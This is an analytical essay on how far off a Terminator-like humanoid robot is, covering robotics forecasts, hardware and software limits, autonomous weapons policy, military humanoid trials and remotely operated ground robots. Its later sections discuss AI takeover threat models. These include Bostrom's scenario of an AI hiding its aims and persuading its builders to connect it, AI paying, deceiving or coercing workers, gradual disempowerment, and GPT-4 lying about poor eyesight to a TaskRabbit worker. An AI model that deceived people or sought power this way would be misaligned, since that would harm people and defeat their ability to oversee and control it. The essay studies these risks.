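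Most of the forecasters would benefit if people believed them. Huang's company sells computers to robot makers long before their robots earn any money, and Musk needs investors to value Tesla for products it doesn't yet sell. Brooks has the opposite interest, because customers who give up on humanoids might buy wheeled robots from his company, Robust.AI. The company also publishes his predictions on its website. Gartner has less at stake in which kind of robot succeeds, though it sells advice about robots.

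Some of these forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Gartner counts companies, not robots, so Tesla could have thousands of Optimus robots in its own factories and still count as one company. Brooks's forecast requires a profit, and the first robots from Tesla's line will go to an internal programme to collect training data, so Musk could meet his production target without proving Brooks wrong.

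Market researchers disagree with Musk about numbers. At its target rate of 20,000 robots a week, Tesla would build 100,000 in five weeks, but TrendForce forecast in 2025 that the whole industry would not ship that many in a year until around 2032. Musk warned investors that growth would be slow at first. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), a Russian news report, says the target rate is at least a year away and that engineers still have to sort out about 10,000 components and production parts.

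Musk's record on Optimus gives little reason to trust the date. In January 2025, he told investors he expected Tesla to build several thousand robots that year. In October 2026, Tesla said the robots now leaving its line were the first it had made to production quality.

Brooks's forecasts are easier to check because he has published a scorecard of his predictions every year since 2018, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* has sections on what he nearly got wrong and on developments he missed. Keeping score doesn't make a particular forecast right, and Brooks was too pessimistic about some household tasks that robots completed within months of his essay on dexterity.

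### From a factory humanoid to the film machine

None of the robots in the table would be a Terminator. Gartner expects most humanoids in production through 2028 to work in tightly controlled places. Drives & Controls' *Less than 20 humanoid developers will have real applications by 2028* (2026) reports that the firm thinks the hype about them exceeds their readiness for large-scale use. Musk wants Optimus to start with repetitive and dangerous industrial jobs. Such a robot could be very useful even if it couldn't navigate an unfamiliar house.

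To become the machine in the testable claim near the start, a factory humanoid would need several more abilities:

- It would have to open doors, climb stairs and recover from mistakes in places that nobody had prepared for it.
- It would have to work out how to do an unfamiliar job from a spoken request, which robots still do badly.
- It would have to remember what it had seen for at least an hour.
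- It would have to run all the necessary models on its own computer.

A robot that fully matched the one in the film would also need to chase people through traffic, keep working after serious damage, repair its own hands and find energy for decades. Conversation is the only major ability that existing software largely provides, although running a good language model on the robot alongside everything else would use memory and computing time.

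Brooks's date is weaker evidence about a military robot than about a commercial one, because an army could pay for a machine that never made a profit and lacked the safety record that a factory demands. Even so, it is usually reasonable to treat the date of the first profitable factory humanoid as the earliest possible date for a Terminator, because factory work provides money, data and better parts.

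### Whether many missing parts mean a long delay

Whether a machine with many unmet requirements is far away depends on how those requirements are related, but the argument assumes that it must be. Suppose five problems would take 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 years to solve. If engineers had to solve them in order, the work would take 32 years. Separate teams working on all five at once would need 10 years, plus time to combine the results.

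Probabilities work in a similar way. If each of the five had a 50% chance of being solved by 2040, and success on one made no difference to the others, the chance of solving them all would be:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = about 3%

If one breakthrough would solve all five, the chance would be 50%. The number of missing parts would then tell us almost nothing.

Better learning software could help with unfamiliar tasks, remembering events and some kinds of dexterity, and more efficient models would reduce the computing and memory that a robot has to carry. These improvements could happen together and quite suddenly. Finger motors, worn gears and the supply of DRAM are separate problems, and the film's power cell is almost unrelated to any of them. The argument for a long delay is therefore stronger for the complete film machine than for a robot that only has to get through an unfamiliar house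 and do an hour's work, because more of what the simpler robot lacks is software.

The order of events is also not very informative. A robot that needs a new kind of memory can't be built until that memory exists. If the robot doesn't need one, the arrival of HBM4 in data centres doesn't indicate how soon the robot will follow. Figure already runs its humanoids on low-power chips, so at least some progress doesn't depend on new architectures.

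### The case for an early surprise

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. AI experts generally expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, were among the furthest off. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

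This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that household robots are decades away, but the evidence is indirect. A mathematics model can attempt thousands of problems in a day without breaking anything, and software can check many of the answers. Todd's finding about company leaders also gives only limited support to Huang and Musk, since a leader who is slightly optimistic about software may be far too optimistic about robot hands and factories. The best example of surprising physical progress is in running, where humanoids went from falling at the starting line to beating the human half-marathon record in a year.

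AI research may also be speeding up. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well the estimate applies to poorly specified tasks such as tidying a room.

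A simple formula shows how much a faster pace of software research could shorten a robot project:

new total = time for physical work + time for software work ÷ speed-up

Suppose a project would take ten years, with six for building and testing hardware and four for software. Doubling the speed of the software work would cut the total to eight years, and making it ten times as fast would cut it to 6.4. If hardware took four years and software six, the same tenfold speed-up would cut the total to 4.6. The time saved depends heavily on how much of the remaining work is physical, and nobody has measured that for humanoids.

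### Factories, motors and trials

AI is starting to shorten chip design. In July, Intel said it would use Google's Gemini to automate and accelerate its chip development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Intel says it's going to lean on Google's Gemini* (2026). Manufacturing is harder to speed up. Jim McGregor, an analyst on the neXt Curve podcast, estimated that NVIDIA or AMD would need about 18 months, or a year at best, to move existing products to Intel's factories, because they would have to make and check test wafers first. Samsung doesn't expect to make HBM at its new Pyeongtaek plant until 2028.

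Companies also have to choose a design before they know what AI will need. Google plans its hardware two to three years ahead, according to Vahdat. Roach (2026) reports in *Nvidia says it’s ‘absurd’ to assume that company predicted the agentic moment* that NVIDIA denied having foreseen the rise of software agents when it designed Vera, a CPU it now sells for them. Vera turned out to be useful anyway, but a robot chip designed today could end up suited to an older kind of model.

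Better programs have already kept robots running longer on the same motors by using them more gently. AI could also search through designs for gears and fingers much faster than an engineer can, but someone still has to build each promising design, test how it handles heat and drops, and find a supplier. The Russian report on Optimus lists the robot's hands and China's restrictions on rare-earth magnets among the unsolved problems, and faster programming would do little about the restrictions.

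A company with enough robots can run field trials faster. Musk told investors that Optimus has no equivalent of the data from Tesla's millions of cars, so the company plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. Practising for 12 hours a day, 10,000 robots would collect 5,000 years of experience a year. They would reach Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years in 20 years, and 20,000 robots would reach it in 10. A more efficient learning method might need much less practice, but if all the robots folded the same towels, the total would greatly overstate the variety of their experience.

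Endurance is harder to test quickly. A company can test many robots at once to find rare faults, but even running around the clock, a robot needs about 20 months to reproduce five years of eight-hour days. Simulation can help engineers guess which joints will fail in the fifth year, but they need worn-out robots to check whether the simulation is right.

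## Whether a dangerous machine must be a humanoid robot

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that one kind of machine is distant. A machine can be dangerous without resembling the T-800. Three simpler cases are a weapon that selects its own targets in one narrow task, a simple body that a person or system controls remotely, and software that acts through networks, money and people. The table shows how each case affects the premises.

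| Premise | Narrow weapon | Remotely directed body | Software acting through people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real-time deadlines | Holds | Holds | Mostly falls |
| 2. Very large computing power | Falls | Falls, or a data centre supplies it | A data centre supplies it |
| 3. Very large memory | Falls | Falls, or a data centre supplies it | A data centre supplies it |
| 4. No way to carry or reach the computer | Falls | Falls while the link works | Irrelevant without a body |
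| 5. Inadequate bodies and skills | Mostly falls | Mostly falls | Falls while people do the physical work |

### A weapon with one narrow task

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and attack targets based on sensor data instead of human input. An armed drone that flies itself but leaves a person to pick the target and order the shot does not meet this definition. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* (2026), an Emirati news report, cites the International Committee of the Red Cross's position that a person using an autonomous weapon may know what type of target it will attack but not whom it will hit or when.

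Such a weapon still has to act before its target moves, so premise 1 holds. Premises 2 and 3 depended mainly on the need to handle unfamiliar tasks and remember events, and a weapon with one job has little need to do either. TurboVLA's results on practised tasks show how small a model can be when the job is fixed. A small computer is easy to carry, so premise 4 no longer applies, and neither does most of premise 5 if the machine never has to climb stairs or use its hands.

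Even a weapon that isn't humanoid would be harder to build if it had to follow the laws of war. The ICRC points out that a fighter who drops his weapon and surrenders becomes protected within seconds, and that recognising a surrender may require understanding a gesture in context. To obey this rule reliably, a weapon would need some of the general understanding that robots lack. One that ignored the rule would be more dangerous and also easier to build, because the limits of today's AI would hinder it less.

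On November 21, 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The group can also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries wanted to negotiate binding rules, but Al Bayan reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus. Delegates settled a dispute over the wording by replacing "negotiate" with "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Countries that reject the text could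 carry on as before, even if the experts finish on time in 2028.

American policy doesn't require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, according to a former Pentagon official whose office revised the policy in 2023. In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the official calls the common belief that it does a myth. The policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons either, but senior officials must review some kinds before the military starts to acquire them and again before it uses them. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the current directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that President Trump ordered an updated version in June. Hultz (2026), in *A new era of robotic systems is here, and it's not Skynet*, reassures readers partly by citing human-in-the-loop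 requirements, but for American weapons that reassurance depends more on commanders' custom than on a rule.

The Pentagon is also reorganising around such machines. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* gives a target date of October 1, 2027, but notes that the command is still a concept. The president can create it, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation.

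The Army ordered its own version a day later. According to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026), the Army wants to field several types of autonomous system by fiscal 2028, including artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats and equipment for clearing obstacles. The list includes no humanoids. In his memo, Hegseth stresses cheap, precise weapons in enormous numbers, nearly the opposite of a single, extremely capable T-800.

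### Humanoids offered for military work

Armies are interested in humanoids, but there is little evidence yet that humanoids are useful to them. The US Army's xTechHumanoid contest drew 103 proposals and ended in September with five winners. Four of them had entered components or software, such as batteries and touch sensors. The fifth, IHMC Robotics, entered a complete robot called Alex.

Military Times' *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (2026) describes Alex's performance. The robot followed spoken commands across a field, then walked through woods while a person steered it by remote control. It picked up a small shovel and dug, but failed to get the soil into a bucket. It finally collapsed and was taken away on a gurney.

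Robert Griffin, a senior researcher at IHMC, told Military Times that each of the Army's requirements was beyond current technology on its own. For example, he said no robot can run at 28 miles an hour with a 50-pound load for 24 hours. That speed, about 12.5 metres a second, is faster than the average speed of the robot that won the 100 metres in August, which ran for less than nine seconds. Premise 5 is therefore still right about the machine the Army wants.

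Sankaet Pathak, chief executive of the San Francisco start-up Foundation Future Industries, said in Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* that the company had deployed about ten humanoids, including in pilot programmes in Ukraine. He hopes armies will one day send humanoids into a building to find a target instead of bombing the building. The company has also promoted a $24 million Pentagon contract.

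The claim about Ukraine looks false. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reports that a journalist who accompanied the company's team said its two robots never crossed the border. Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology organisation, confirmed that no demonstration took place. Foundation's co-founder Mike LeBlanc then wrote that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo". News reports, including RBC-Ukraine's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* in November, have continued to repeat the original claim, which makes the story look better supported than it is.

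Foundation's claim to a $24 million Pentagon deal is misleading. According to IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal*, the work came through a company Foundation had bought and a research partner, not through new awards to Foundation itself. TecnoAndroid's *Foundation, stipendi saltati alla startup di robot di Eric Trump* identifies the partner as the research institute IHMC, which won a Navy contract of about that size in 2025. Foundation based its Phantom MK-1 robot on Alex, the design that collapsed at the Army's contest.

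Focal News reports that Phantom failed to finish a mortar-loading task in 15 minutes during a visit in July. Its maker, Foundation, told RBC-Ukraine that a person should keep the final decision on using force, but it hasn't ruled out armed versions for the US military. The company missed payroll at the end of October, so it may not survive long enough to build them. In early December, *Foundation Future Industries, stipendi saltati e CEO sotto accusa* (Violante, 2026) found no documented use of humanoids in real military operations.

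### A simple body under remote direction

Scott Patterson, a former Marine who runs a robotics company, watched Phantom's mortar demonstration and said the job didn't need a humanoid. The war in Ukraine supports his view. eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* cites figures from Brave1 showing that Ukraine used ground robots in more than 7,000 operations in January 2026. Brave1 promotes this technology, so it has a reason to overstate the number, but even a tenth of it would far exceed anything humanoids have done in a war.

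Most of these missions moved supplies, but 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots* describes Ukrainian reports of Russian soldiers surrendering to ground robots. A robot doesn't need hands to capture a soldier who can walk. 404 Media doubts that replacing infantry with such robots will change the course of the war.

Premises 2 and 3 are false for a remotely operated robot, because a person does the seeing, planning and remembering. If software directs the robot instead, that software can run in a data centre. A robot on wheels or tracks avoids the problems of balance and falling, and one that only carries or pushes things needs no fingers. Ukraine's government is also interested in combat humanoids, but Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expects simpler wheeled machines to win out because they are cheaper to make in large numbers.

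The weakness is again jamming. War on the Rocks cites this as one reason the war has made AI-enabled weapons seem necessary. Jamming also gives armies a strong motive to turn the second case into the first.

### Software that acts through people

Most writers who warn of an AI catastrophe are not thinking of robots. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, lists worry about robots as a myth in *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. It argues that the danger is a highly intelligent system whose goals conflict with people's, and that such a system would need only an internet connection to cause harm. The system could make money on financial markets, manipulate leaders, and pay or trick people into doing its physical work. The institute compares this to how people control tigers through intelligence rather than strength.

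Nick Bostrom describes how this might happen in *Superintelligence* (2014). His scenario has four stages:

1. Researchers build an AI that is good at designing AI.
2. The AI improves itself until it is far better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking and research.
3. It hides its aims while it gathers resources. If its builders have cut it off from the internet, it might talk them into connecting it.
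4. It acts openly once it is too strong for people to stop, perhaps using weapons or factories based on technology it has invented.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect an AI to have people do physical work for it at first, because many people will do a job for money without asking who is paying. They cite Truth Terminal, an AI with an account on X, which received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen in 2024. This example shows that people will give an AI money, though a human creator supervised the account. The book also tells a story, not presented as a forecast, about an AI that keeps human industry running until the AI can manage without it.

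Software of this kind faces few real-time deadlines, since an email or a payment can usually wait a few seconds. Like Skynet, it can run in data centres and has no body to power, cool or teach to move.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) gives early evidence that AI can get people to do things for it. In a test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker gave it the answer. The researchers had to operate the website for it. The test shows that an AI can deceive a stranger to get a small favour, but getting thousands of engineers to run a power grid would be much harder.

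### Dependence on human labour

The main counter-argument is that software can't look after its own hardware. It goes like this:

1. An AI runs on chips that need electricity, cooling and repairs.
2. People operate the power plants, mend the cables, and build and replace the chips.
3. Robots can't yet do most of this work.
4. An AI that killed these people, or lost their cooperation, would therefore stop working.

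Electricity is the most urgent of these needs. Some generators might run unattended for a while, but faults and fuel shortages would shut down much of a power grid long before most of the chips wore out. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a rough idea of how long chips last. During 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, faults in the GPUs and their memory interrupted the work 220 times:

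220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = about 9% a year

If every fault had ruined a GPU and nobody replaced the ruined ones, half the GPUs would still work after about seven years. An AI could therefore run for several years without new chips, but it would probably need electrical engineers within a month.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky considers the point that people could switch off the servers AIs run on. He grants that this would make it harder for AIs to overpower humanity. But he doesn't find it very comforting, because a large population of capable AIs would probably find a way to protect some of their computers and build up resources from there.

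One reply to the counter-argument is that an AI could pay people to keep working. This reply is quite convincing as long as the AI stays hidden. Power-station workers already supply electricity to customers they never meet, and an AI with a bank account could be one more customer. Payment works less well once people know that the AI is trying to take over, because some would refuse to work for it and governments could freeze its accounts.

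Deception has a similar limit. It can work very well for a single task, since each person may see only a harmless part of the plan. Hiding the truth from millions of workers for decades would be much harder, although they might be willing to work for an AI they knew about if it managed things well and paid them reliably.

Coercion is the most worrying reply because it could combine the third case with the first. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by replacing the people whose cooperation a coup needs. A weapon that can threaten a power-station worker is far easier to build than a robot that can do the worker's job, so an AI, or a person using one, could control human labour without robots that could replace it. But the weapons would also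 need maintenance, and the people doing it would have a reason and an opportunity to sabotage them.

The last reply is that the world might not lack capable robots for long. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast industry could grow in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They think that AI directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Once robots could do the physical work as well, they estimate that robots and their factories could double about once a year using existing types of technology. Starting from the 550,000 humanoids implied by Counterpoint's forecast for 2030, annual production that doubled every year through 2036 would give:

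550,000 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64) = about 70 million robots

That is roughly the number of people who work in the world's energy industry. But the doubling depends on robots that can build and repair almost everything in their own supply chain, including chip factories and mines. Today's robots, which fail at most unfamiliar tasks, can't do that at scale. The estimate is therefore little help in predicting when the growth would start, but it suggests that people might have only a few years to respond once it did.

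### How the need for robots depends on the harm

An AI system needs no robot to steal money, spread false information or disable a hospital's computers. A single-purpose weapon or a remotely driven vehicle can kill someone without resembling a person. The difficulty of building a T-800 therefore provides almost no protection against harm on this scale.

Mass harm doesn't require capable robots either. An army could use very large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons, or a small group could use software to do damage that once took a large organisation. An AI's dependence on human labour protects people only if the attacker wants the AI to keep running. An AI that planned ahead would have a reason not to destroy the power stations it relied on, but a human attacker might not care what happened to the AI, and a badly designed AI might pursue its goal without considering what would happen to it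 afterwards.

Lasting loss of human control is different because someone or something has to keep the system running for decades. For an AI to get rid of people altogether and keep running, it would need robots or other machinery that could do nearly all the physical work its computers depend on. The problems with hands, repairs and unfamiliar tasks are obstacles to that outcome, whether or not the robots are humanoid.

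An AI could still hold power over people who stayed alive and did the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a slower route in which no AI attacks anyone. Companies and governments replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better. As they need people less as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, they have less reason to act in people's interests.

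If robots were still bad at physical work, this process would be slower, because the people who do that work would keep some bargaining power. Unlike office workers whose jobs AI had already taken, electricians and technicians could strike or refuse to maintain a data centre. But they would have to recognise the danger and act together before robots could replace them.
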